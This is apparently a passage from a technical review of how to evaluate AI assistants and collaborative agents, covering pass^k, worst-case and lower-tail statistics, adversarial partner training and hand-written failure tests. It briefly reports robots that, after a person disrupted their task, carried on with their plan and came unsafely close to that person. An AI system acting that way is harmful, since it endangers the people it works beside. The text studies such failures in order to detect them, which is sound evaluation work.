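When failures are scattered across users, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the failures are concentrated among certain users, the chance is the share of users whom the assistant never fails.

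If the failure is an injury, scattered failures hurt more people than concentrated ones, which hurt the same few people repeatedly, at least until they stop using the assistant. Rabanser and colleagues regard failures on a fixed set of tasks as more manageable, because developers can find and fix them or add safeguards. That is true for developers if the failing tasks are easy to identify, but users who need those tasks done get no help in the meantime.

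Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, give the standard estimate. If task $x$ has $c_x$ successes in $n$ attempts,

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\binom{c_x}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

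The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts.

If the attempts in the table are repeats for the same user, pass^8 is 43% when failures are scattered and 90% when they are concentrated. Pass^8 therefore distinguishes two patterns with the same mean, but the assistant that never helps one user in ten gets the better score. Its pass@8 is 90%, compared with almost 100% for the other assistant, so the two measures together show the difference.

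The outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use has the same problem. It averages $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on a task. A task that the assistant always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes, so the assistant with concentrated failures gets a perfect score. The assistant with scattered failures gets 0.64.

Evaluators can also misread pass^k, which measures repeated success on one task, as the chance of success across different users. *AgentWorld* (2026) considers an agent with eight successes in ten trials and estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. For eight independently chosen users and a mean success rate of 80%, that chance is about 17%, whether failures are scattered or concentrated. The pass^8 estimate is also very unstable with so few trials. Nine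 successes would give 20%, and seven would give zero.

A third limitation is that pass^k gives a missed deadline and an injury equal weight. Evaluators can define success as the absence of a severe failure, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, spread randomly across episodes, still gives a pass^8 of 99.2%, which is hard to tell apart from 100%. For rare events, recording which user and goal each failure involved is more useful. Suppose 100 users complete ten episodes each and three severe failures occur, all with the same user. If failures were spread randomly, only about one in 14,000 tests with three failures would show this pattern.

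### Repeated success in recent tests

Raising the mean success rate to the power $k$ gives pass^k only if attempts are independent and every task has the same success rate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that repeated runs are often not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, only 2% of tasks would have been completed all eight times. Much of the agent's success must therefore have come from tasks it could do almost every time. In its own tests of 23,392 episodes, *Beyond pass@1* found that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became more complex.

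*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of attempts and had a pass^20 of 46.89%. It ranked fifth by mean success but second by pass^20, behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.53%. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%.

A pass^3 score near zero is hard to interpret without pass@3. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, sorts its tasks into three groups, and 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero in one of them. None of those agents got any task in that group entirely right in all three attempts, but they could have failed a given task once or all three times. Pass@3 separates these cases because it counts the tasks an agent got right at least once.

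Some inconsistency comes from unclear goals. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran a GPT-5 agent ten times on each of a set of computer tasks. It succeeded every time on about 36% of tasks, never on about 22%, and only sometimes on the other 42%. In a separate experiment with three runs per task, they rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. The share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded (Pass^3) rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Real users rarely give such precise instructions, so tests with fully specified tasks may overstate how reliable an assistant would be for them.

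Personal assistants have to discover goals for themselves in OptionWorld, a benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*. It simulates eight people's lives for 60 days each, with 192 problems that the assistant has to notice and deal with, such as an insurer that wrongly lists a premium as unpaid. The assistant never sees the list. The researchers ran each system three times:

| System | Mean success (%) | Problems solved every time | Solved once or twice | Never solved |
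|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3 | 37 | 112 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 35 | 71 | 86 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 35.8 | 34 | 70 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7 | 17 | 85 | 90 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 20 | 54 | 118 |

DeepSeek's mean is 12 points above Fable's, but the number of problems it solved every time is only two higher. Gemini has a higher mean than Grok but a lower number of such problems. A sixth system, GPT-6 Astra, had the highest mean, 61.6%, but it ran in a different setup.

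Failures were fairly concentrated, with 64.8% of them across all six systems coming from problems that the same system failed in all three runs. The five systems in the table failed a problem in all three runs 425 times in total. In 305 of those cases, another of the five solved the problem at least once, so most of these failures weren't on impossible problems.

The benchmark gives every missed problem equal weight, so these figures don't show how many failures were severe. The outcomes also aren't independent. DeepSeek solved 54.7%, 33.3% and 56.8% of the problems in its three runs, a standard deviation of 13 points. If the 192 outcomes in each run were independent, chance would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.6 points. Problems in the same simulated life share a limited number of daily actions and the assistant's saved notes, so one early mistake may affect several of them. A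 confidence interval that treated all 576 outcomes as independent would be much too narrow.

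## Worst-case and lower-tail statistics

An assistant can serve one goal or one group of users badly in every episode without ever causing a severe failure. A statistic that focuses on the lowest results will reveal this problem, which a count of severe failures would miss.

Let $J_i$ be the mean return in stratum $i$ and $J_i^*$ the best return achievable there. *Worst-case return* is the lowest stratum mean over a stated set of goals or users. *Worst-case regret* is the largest regret over the same set:

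$$J_{\min}=\min_i J_i\qquad\qquad R_{\max}=\max_i\,(J_i^*-J_i)$$

In the two-assistant example, suppose that an assistant told the goal would score 95 on either one:

| | Mean return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Assistant A | 82 | 10 | 85 |
| Assistant B | 79.5 | 75 | 20 |

Both criteria favour B by a wide margin, no matter how common goal 2 is. Worst-case return is also the lowest mean return an assistant could have under any goal frequencies, because the mean is lowest when every episode has the goal on which the assistant does worst. It therefore suits an evaluator who knows nothing about how common each goal is.

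### When return and regret disagree

The lowest return may come from a goal that nobody can achieve. Suppose the users of a robot arm want either to open a jar or to lift a pan that is too heavy for the arm, and the benchmark gives partial credit for the pan:

| | Jar | Pan | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 90 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Assistant C | 50 | 12 | 12 | 40 |
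| Assistant D | 88 | 8 | 8 | 4 |

C has the higher worst-case return because it scores 4 points more on the impossible task, but D scores 38 points more on the jar task and has the lower worst-case regret.

Regret has the opposite weakness. It treats a fall from 12 to 8 the same as a fall from 90 to 86, but the first might mean dropping the pan instead of putting it down. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) prefer worst-case return when results below some threshold are unacceptable, as in surgery.

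Regret also requires an estimate of the best achievable return. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with medical data, where the best score any model could reach differs between groups of patients.

### Training for the worst case

Villin and colleagues studied ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. The partner's role is like the user's in an assistance game, since the agent doesn't know the partner's habits or preferences. The researchers compared several ways of choosing training partners:

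- Self-play: the agent practises only with copies of itself.
- Fictitious play: it practises with earlier versions of itself.
- Uniform mix: it meets every partner in a training set equally often.
- Maximin return: the mix shifts during training towards the partners with which the agent scores lowest.
- Minimax regret: the mix shifts towards the partners with which its regret is largest.

The first test was three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against nine simple partners. In each round, both players get 4 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. These are the results with the training partners:

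| Training | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Uniform mix | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Fictitious play | 7.06 | 0.14 | 10.56 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 |
| Random actions | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

Compared with the uniform mix, maximin training lowered the average by 0.85 points (10%) and minimax-regret training lowered it by 0.31 (about 4%).

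The maximin agent has the best worst-case return, but its worst-case regret is higher than a random agent's. One of the partners always defects, and no agent can score more than 3 against it. Maximin training concentrated on this partner, so the agent mostly learned to defect and never learned how to respond to cooperation. The tests also pair each agent with a copy of itself. Two copies that always defect get 3 points each instead of a possible 12, which would account for the regret of 9.

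Villin and colleagues then tested the agents with 512 new partners whose behaviour was close to that of the original nine. The maximin agent now had the highest average, 8.34, compared with 8.07 for the uniform mix, and its worst-case return was still 3.00.

They also proved a limit on how far worst-case return can fall with new partners. If every new partner's action probabilities differ from those of some training partner by less than $\epsilon$ in total, the fall is less than

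$$\frac{\epsilon T^2\rho}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the largest reward in one step. With the test's $\epsilon$ of 0.5, three rounds and a largest reward of 5, the limit is 11.25 points. The maximin agent's worst-case return was only 3 to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The limit also grows with the square of the number of steps, so it is even less useful for long episodes.

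The second test was a cooking game in which two players deliver soup for 20 points a dish. Each training method had ten training partners and three runs in each of two kitchens. These are the results with ten new partners, with standard errors:

| Training | Average return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin return | 195.7 ± 6.2 | 66.0 ± 6.8 | 266.4 ± 10.1 |
| Minimax regret | 172.2 ± 15.4 | 65.1 ± 16.0 | 248.2 ± 28.4 |
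| Uniform mix | 151.4 ± 19.5 | 33.6 ± 5.9 | 327.1 ± 14.0 |
| Fictitious play | 152.2 ± 16.8 | 16.7 ± 11.7 | 369.7 ± 19.7 |
| Self-play | 117.4 ± 12.5 | 6.7 ± 3.5 | 367.5 ± 11.6 |

Maximin training raised the average return by 44 points compared with the uniform mix and roughly doubled the worst-case return.

However, this doesn't show that robustness can always be gained without lowering average return. The agent trained on the uniform mix averaged 209.7 with its own training partners, while the maximin agent averaged 266.9 with them, so uniform training had not found the policy with the highest average. Villin and colleagues suggest that the shifting mix worked like a curriculum and made learning easier. On patient data, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* found that none of the methods it tested consistently beat ordinary training, even on worst-case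 performance.

### Unrealistic worst cases

A common objection to worst-case criteria is that the worst case may never occur in practice. This problem is most serious when training or testing can generate new partners, because a partner that ruins every episode will always be the worst case.

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in rounds. Each round generates a new partner with which the agent has high regret, then trains the agent with all the partners so far. Choosing partners for high regret alone can produce bad ones. Suppose a partner can choose between an action that guarantees 5 points whatever the agent does and one that gives 1 point if the agent responds correctly and 0 otherwise. The first action causes no regret, so a partner that maximises regret chooses the second and lowers everyone's score.

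ROTATE therefore also rewards the partner for being competent, meaning that it can do well with a suitable teammate. If competence has weight $\lambda$, a simplified version of the method guarantees that the partner's best achievable return is at least

$$\frac{\lambda V_{\max}+V_{\min}}{\lambda+1}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the best return that any partner could achieve with its ideal teammate and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest return that any partner could have with the current agent. On a scale from 0 to 100, a weight of 1 guarantees a best achievable return of at least 50, and a weight of 4 guarantees at least 80.

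But a partner could pass this test and still make the episode fail whenever the agent does something the ideal teammate never would. The full method therefore checks competence from states reached during training as well as from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this in a small game with an action that ends the episode at a loss. Partners trained only to maximise regret from the start almost always chose that action in over a third of the game's 341 states, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it in any state.

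The main experiments covered a foraging game and five cooking layouts, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each. The table shows three of the layouts. Worst-case results are fractions of the best score the researchers could find for the same partner, so they are closer to regret than to raw return.

| Training method | Forced Coordination: mean | Worst case | Coordination Ring: mean | Worst case | Asymmetric Advantages: mean | Worst case |
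|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 107.0 | 0.47 | 115.5 | 0.42 | 251.7 | 0.56 |
| Partners that minimise return | 36.3 | 0.16 | 77.9 | 0.26 | 258.6 | 0.64 |
| COLE | 77.7 | 0.32 | 101.6 | 0.22 | 172.7 | 0.34 |
| PAIRED | 50.5 | 0.26 | 101.6 | 0.33 | 186.2 | 0.40 |

Two earlier methods, COLE and PAIRED, have the same mean on Coordination Ring, but PAIRED's worst-case result is 50% higher than COLE's.

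Training with partners that minimise return produced the lowest worst-case result in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone and a partner that never helps gives the agent nothing to learn from. The same method was best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can finish a dish alone. ROTATE had the highest mean and worst-case results in the other five tasks.

An evaluator can set a similar limit by including only simulated users who could succeed with the right help. But the evaluator should state the limit, because it could exclude the kind of real user who struggles with every assistant.

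Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, limit the worst case differently. During training, an imaginary opponent changes the partner's behaviour to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for moving far from what the partner actually does. The same idea works for goal frequencies. If $w$ is the actual mix of goals, an assistant's score is

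$$\min_p\left[\sum_i p_iJ_i+\frac1\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(p,w)\right]$$

where $p$ is any other mix and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $w$. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the score is close to the mean. When $\tau$ is very large, it is close to the worst-case return. With $\tau=0.05$, Assistant A's score is 53 and B's is 79.4.

In a cooking game where each agent lost reward for its own movements, ordinary training produced agents that left the work to their partners, so two such agents did badly together. Agents trained with Qu and colleagues' method shared the work and scored higher, even with their training partners. In a game of tag, agents trained with this method did slightly worse than ordinarily trained agents when playing with their training partners, but much better with new ones.

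They also trained pairs of small language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. Both models had to give the right answer. Mean accuracy over six pairings of different models rose from 68% to 73%, and accuracy for the worst pairing rose from 57.3% to 61.6%. The results have no error margins, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

### The lower-tail mean

Even a realistic worst case can determine the choice of assistant by itself. Suppose the lowest score for both assistants A and B comes from a goal held by one user in a million, on which A scores 10 and B scores 11. Worst-case return then ranks B above A, even if A scores much higher for everyone else.

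The *lower-tail mean* limits this influence by averaging over the worst stated fraction of episodes or strata. In finance it is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(t)\,dt$$

where $F^{-1}(t)$ is the return that marks off the lowest share $t$ of results. A goal that occurs once in a million episodes makes up at most 0.002% of the worst 5%, so it has almost no effect.

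For the two assistants, with each episode counted at the mean for its goal, the results are:

| Worst fraction | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 82 | 79.5 |
| 50% | 74 | 79 |
| 20% | 50 | 77.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 75 |

B ranks higher than A for any fraction below 75%. Goal 2 accounts for 13.3% of the worst 75% of episodes, the same share at which B overtakes A on mean return.

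The lower-tail mean also sets a minimum for the average score of any group at least as large as the tail, even if nobody has identified that group. Suppose 100 users take a test and the 20 with the lowest scores average 55. Any other group of 20 must average at least 55, because replacing someone in the lowest 20 with someone outside it can't lower the average. A larger group can't average less either, because it must include people from outside the lowest 20. So no group of 20 or more of these users averages below 55, whether it is defined by experience, handedness, age or a combination of these.

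Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the general version of this result. The lower-tail mean for $\alpha$ equals the lowest average over all subgroups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population. (They work with losses, so their tail is the upper one.)

They suggest two ways to choose $\alpha$. One is to use the size of the smallest group the evaluator knows to be important. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they take the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which gives 5%. The other is to set a minimum acceptable result and find the smallest group size for which that minimum is still guaranteed. If the minimum is the unassisted score of 60, A meets it for every group that makes up at least 26.7% of episodes, and B meets it for groups of any size.

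### Which characteristics the evaluator has to record

The guarantee covers only subgroups defined by characteristics (covariates) the evaluator has recorded. Suppose the assistant averages 80 on every goal, but the 10% of users with a hand tremor average 26 and the others average 86. If the evaluator records only the goal, the lower-tail mean is 80 whatever fraction of users it covers. If the evaluator also records tremor, the mean for the worst 10% is 26.

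Useful characteristics are those that might affect how well the assistant works, such as the goal, the user's experience and the input device. The analysis should examine them jointly, because a problem may affect only one combination. Li and colleagues show that the warfarin model's errors vary significantly between combinations of age and race.

An evaluator could avoid the choice by taking the tail over individual episodes, which gives a valid bound for every subgroup, recorded or not. But this bound also covers groups that have only bad luck in common. If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time for everyone, the worst 10% of its episodes are all failures, so the bound is a success rate of zero, although no real group of users has a rate below 90%.

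Some combinations of characteristics include only a few episodes, so Li and colleagues train a model on part of the data to predict the loss from those characteristics. They calculate the tail from the model's predictions for the rest of the data, then correct for the model's errors.

Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply the same method to the effect of a treatment. For an assistant, this would be the gain over the unassisted baseline. If different people work with and without the assistant, the method needs several assumptions:

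- Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets help doesn't depend on how well they would do with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
- Every kind of person has some chance of being in either group.
- One person's help doesn't affect another person's result.
- The results for each kind of person stay the same when the mix of people changes.

One of their examples is the effect of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, on visits to the doctor. In 2009 data on 82,993 people, the average effect was positive and statistically significant. But it was not significant for the worst-affected 80% of people, so a fairly small change in the population could make the average effect insignificant too. In later years the average effect did lose its significance as the population changed.

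Their second example held up much better. Americans were more likely to say that the government spends too much on "welfare" than on "assistance to the poor", and this difference remained significant for subgroups as small as 20%.

Guarantees for smaller groups require more data. To detect an effect of size $\epsilon$ with 80% probability, a study needs about $6.2\,\sigma_\alpha^2/\epsilon^2$ participants, where $\sigma_\alpha^2$ measures the uncertainty of the tail estimate and generally grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. The tail includes only people who took part, so it gives no guarantee for kinds of people the study left out.

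### The lowest observed score is too low

Suppose an assistant has a true success rate of 90% on each of 20 goals, and the evaluator runs 20 episodes per goal. Chance alone will make some goals look worse than others. On average, the lowest observed success rate will be about 76%.

| Goals | Episodes per goal | True lowest rate | Expected lowest observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 90% | 76% |
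| 100 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 20 | 200 | 90% | 86% |
| 20, one of them harder | 20 | 75% | 71% |

The bias grows with the number of goals, so a benchmark that covers more goals makes the same assistant look worse. The bias can also hide real differences. In the last row, one goal has a true success rate of 75% and the others have 90%. The true minimum is 15 points lower than in the first row, but the expected observed minimum is only 5 points lower.

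*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that estimates of subgroup performance from real test data can be far too high or too low by chance. It proposes adding synthetic test data, which reduced the largest errors in its experiments.

A simpler solution, for evaluators who can run more episodes, is to use the first set of results to choose the lowest-scoring goal, then estimate its success rate from new episodes only. In the first row of the table, the new estimate would average 90%. In the last row, evaluators might miss the harder goal, so retesting several of the lowest-scoring goals is safer.

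The lower-tail mean is less sensitive to one unlucky goal. In the first row, the four lowest observed rates average about 81%, which is still too low, but by 9 points instead of 14.

### The interquartile mean and performance profiles

Researchers in reinforcement learning often report the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all training runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

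The interquartile mean makes sense for comparing training algorithms when each has only a few runs, because it is less sensitive to outliers such as one extraordinary score in one game, which can dominate an ordinary mean. But if an assistant completely fails on one goal in ten, all of those scores fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean discards. In the two-assistant example, A leads B by 10 points on the interquartile mean (90 to 80), but by only 2.5 on the ordinary mean.

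Failure on up to a quarter of the scores can disappear in this way. Suppose a test has ten goals with ten runs each:

| | Mean | Interquartile mean | Scores above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 on eight goals, 0 on two | 72 | 90 | 80% |
| 88 on every goal | 88 | 88 | 100% |

The last column is one point on a *performance profile*, which Agarwal and colleagues also recommend. For $M$ goals with $N$ runs each and scores $s_{m,n}$, the profile gives the share of scores above every threshold $x$:

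$$\hat P(x)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[s_{m,n}>x]$$

The first assistant's profile drops to 80% just above zero and stays there until 90, because a fifth of its scores are zero. The profile shows the whole distribution of scores, so a reader can use it to calculate the lower-tail mean over runs. Wang and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, but give the worst-case result for each task separately.

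But a performance profile doesn't show which goals the low scores come from, so it can't distinguish scattered failures from concentrated ones.

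## Searching for failures that ordinary test episodes miss

If an assistant fails once in 100,000 episodes, the rule of three means that an evaluator needs about 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. Measuring the failure rate takes longer still. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) gives the approximate number of samples as

$$n\approx\frac{p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

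where $p$ is the failure rate and $\varepsilon$ is the standard error the evaluator wants. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 and a standard error a tenth of that size, $n$ is ten million.

Running more episodes also can't reveal a failure that the simulated user never triggers. A kitchen robot that freezes when someone leaves a plate on the counter could pass every episode if the simulated user always puts plates away.

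Real people are less predictable, but tests with them are small. Nikolaidis (2024) points out in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* that user studies can cover only a limited number of environments and behaviours, and that simulating every possible scenario would take too much computation. Evaluators can instead look for failures deliberately, either by writing tests for situations that seem likely to cause trouble or by training a program to find them.

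### Hand-written tests

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, wrote tests for agents that play a simplified version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. They first tried testing their agents with human partners, but people's behaviour varied so much that the tests would have needed huge samples.

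They borrowed the idea of a unit test from software engineering, where a programmer writes down an unusual input and the output the program should give. In Overcooked, a test consists of a starting position, a partner and the behaviour that counts as a pass within a time limit. There are ten kinds of test in three categories:

| Category | Kinds of test | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
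| Unusual state | 5 | A finished soup is sitting on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual partner | 3 | The agent is blocking a partner who is carrying soup | Move out of the way |
| Partner recognisable only from memory | 2 | The partner stands still, as if away from the keyboard | Take over the partner's tasks |

The researchers brainstormed situations, then turned each into one or two concrete positions where a person could easily say what the agent should do. They discarded the few situations with no obvious right answer. For each of the rest, they made several versions with small changes, such as moving a cook or an object, because a trained agent can pass in one position and fail in an almost identical one. They also watched trained agents play and joined in, behaving in ways that people rarely would. They turned the weaknesses they noticed into more tests. An agent's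 score is the share of successes over 50 runs of the tests.

Knott and colleagues checked that the tests were fair by running a hand-designed planning program on them, with its settings at their most capable. The planner lists the jobs to be done, chooses one and works out a route. It passed 86% of the state tests, 95% of the partner tests and 75% of the memory tests. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%.

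The planner scored 75% on the memory tests, which is odd because it has almost no memory. It tracks only whether it has been stuck for a while, and if so, it moves at random. Knott and colleagues take the score as evidence that the tests reward reasonable behaviour, but it also means that an agent can pass many of these tests without recognising what kind of partner it has.

They also tested two programs that stand in for human players. One is the same planner with settings fitted to recorded human games, and the other imitates the recorded players directly. Validation reward is the average reward a program earns with a fixed set of 20 partners.

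| Program | State tests (%) | Partner tests (%) | Memory tests (%) | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86 | 95 | 75 | – |
| Planner, fitted to human play | 81 | 74 | 53 | 77.7 |
| Imitation model | 21 | 45 | 29 | 71.8 |

The fitted planner's validation reward is only 8% higher than the imitation model's, but the planner passes almost four times as many state tests. When a benchmark uses an imitation model as the user, the model may therefore stop behaving like a person in an unusual state, and the evaluator then learns little about how the assistant would do with a real person.

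### When test scores and average reward disagree

Knott and colleagues used the tests to compare training methods. An agent that has found a good routine has little incentive to explore other situations, so they tried *diverse starts*, in which each training game begins from a position in a recorded game between two people.

Diverse starts raised test scores in almost every combination of test category and training partner. But validation reward stayed about the same for agents trained with imitation models and fell for agents trained with planners, so an evaluator who looked only at average reward would have seen no reason to use diverse starts. These results are averages over four kitchens, and in one of them diverse starts made agents trained with a planner worse at the partner tests.

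A different change, replacing ten of the 20 imitation models used in training with planners, made the average validation reward much higher but left the test scores about the same. The reward probably rose because the validation partners were also half imitation models and half planners. The gain came entirely from one kitchen, where the cooks have to take turns in a narrow corridor.

### Ambiguous situations and missing tests

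In Overcooked, the right action can depend on the partner's preferences, even though both cooks always want to deliver soup. If the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch a dish or an onion. Such ambiguity is much more common when goals are hidden. When a Minecraft player stops after one row of blocks, the assistant's best next move depends on a plan it can't see. Knott and colleagues suggest accepting any of several reasonable responses in such cases. For an assistant, these could include waiting or asking.

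A test score doesn't measure how often an assistant fails in ordinary use, because the tests consist of unusual situations. A perfect score also doesn't show how the assistant would behave in situations that nobody thought to test.

Records of past failures can suggest new tests. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents with AI agents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high levels of autonomy but took different forms. An evaluator should therefore repeat a test at each level of autonomy that users can choose. The researchers also warn that incident records don't capture the interaction in which these failures occur, so they can't supply every test.

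Evaluators can also vary the person's role. *HRIBench* (2026) tests robots with people who give instructions, work alongside the robot or disrupt its task. After a disruption, robots often carried on with their original plan and came unsafely close to the person. A robot can do this and still finish the task, so the failure wouldn't lower its success rate.

### A trained adversary

A program can search through far more user behaviours than a person could write down. But as in worst-case training, a simulated user with complete freedom can ruin every episode. Knott and colleagues decided against a trained adversary because it could stand in front of the serving counter. An evaluator therefore has to limit how strangely the simulated user may behave, and it isn't obvious where to set the limit.

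*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tries many limits instead of choosing one. Its method, RIGID, looks for natural user movements that cause the robot to fail. The paper tests RIGID in a simulation where a robot arm scratches an itch for a seated person. The itch is at one of two places on the person's arm, and only the person knows which. The robot earns reward for scratching the right place and loses reward for touching the person anywhere else. It succeeds if it keeps meaningful contact with the itch for 25 time steps.

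The researchers first trained a simulated user and a robot together. They then kept that user fixed and trained a new robot to help it, which succeeded in nearly 100% of episodes. Finally, they fixed the robot and trained an adversarial user against it:

$$\tilde\pi_H(\lambda)=\arg\max_{\pi'}\left[-R(\pi_R,\pi')-\lambda\,D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_H)\right]$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the robot's policy, $\pi_H$ is the original user's policy and $\pi'$ is a candidate adversary policy. $R$ is the robot's expected return with that candidate, and $D$ measures how much the candidate's movements differ from the original user's. $\lambda$ sets the penalty for unnatural movement.

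Suppose the adversary can choose between three behaviours. The harm column is $-R$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last three columns show harm minus $\lambda D$:

| Behaviour | Harm | Difference $D$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original movement | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | **0.10** | 0.10 |
| Stretching the arm out early | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.45 | −1.80 |
| Flailing | 1.0 | 3 | 0.85 | −0.50 | −14.00 |

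The adversary flails under the smallest penalty and moves like the original user under the largest. At $\lambda=0.5$, it stretches the arm out early, as a real person might well do.

To measure $D$, He and colleagues trained a *discriminator*, a neural network that learns to score the original user's movements near −1 and the adversary's near +1. Its examples of the original user's movements came from 40 recorded episodes, about ten minutes of movement. The adversary and the discriminator train in turns. The adversary adjusts its movements to harm the robot's performance while looking more natural, then the discriminator adjusts to distinguish them from the original user's. An adversary's *naturalness* is the share of its movements that the discriminator classifies as the original user's.

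Naturalness often jumps suddenly as $\lambda$ increases, so a few evenly spaced values could miss the most interesting adversaries. RIGID starts with values between 0.00001 and 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then tries more values where naturalness changed the most. The researchers used six values in each of three rounds and repeated the search with three random seeds. This produced 54 adversaries and took 648 CPU core-hours for each robot.

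They plotted each adversary's naturalness against the harm it did, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and joined the outermost points. This line, the *natural-adversarial frontier*, shows the most harm the search found at each level of naturalness. The area under it gives a single score, and lower is better. If only very unnatural movements cause harm, the line drops early and the area is small.

The area is also an average, so it can hide the same kind of difference that mean return does. One robot might have a harm of 0.5 at every level of naturalness, while another might have a harm of 1 up to a naturalness of 0.5 and none above that. Both areas are 0.5, but the first robot is worse for people who move like the original user. For this reason, He and colleagues recommend looking at the whole line.

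### Results on the itch-scratching task

| Training method | Area under the frontier | Success with ordinary user (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100 |
| Several simulated users | 0.584 | 83 |
| PALM | 0.668 | 95 |
| Ordinary training, then RIGID's failures | 0.473 | 100 |

The first and last robots both always succeed in an ordinary test, so it can't distinguish them, but the search found much more harm from natural movements for the first. Many adversaries with a naturalness between 0.4 and 0.8 caused failures with two robots that differed only in their random seeds.

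However, the score of 0.473 isn't independent of the robot's training. The researchers trained the ordinary robot further with the most harmful users RIGID had found among those with a naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8, then scored it using the same kind of search. A robot could improve on this measure and still fail with movements that RIGID tends to miss.

According to the paper's text, the earlier methods improved on ordinary training. But in its table, PALM, which learns to recognise different styles of movement from a wide range of simulated users, has an area of 0.668, worse than the 0.630 for ordinary training. Training with several simulated users reduced the area, but success with the ordinary user fell to 83%. The table has no error margins, and since the search is partly random, gaps as small as 0.04 may be due to chance.

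### Checks with real people

He and colleagues then tested whether people could find worse failures than RIGID had. Eight novices used the two robots with different seeds in virtual reality, and an expert, one of the researchers, tried to make the robots collide with the person. At any given level of naturalness, RIGID had found movements that were more harmful than those the novices or the expert found. The expert also found the robot with the larger area easier to break, and could send it into an unstable spin just by extending an arm.

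This supports the method, but it doesn't show that RIGID finds every failure. The novices had watched successful episodes and followed instructions to make similar movements, so they were unlikely to do anything very unusual. The researchers repeated the search with another measure of naturalness, which compares groups of movements statistically and needs no discriminator. The second search did worse in some cases but found failures that the first had missed.

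A separate group of 15 novices checked the naturalness scores. They judged whether movements by RIGID's adversaries or similarly scored movements by the virtual-reality users were closer to the original user's. They found no large difference between the two sets, so the discriminator's scores roughly matched human judgement.

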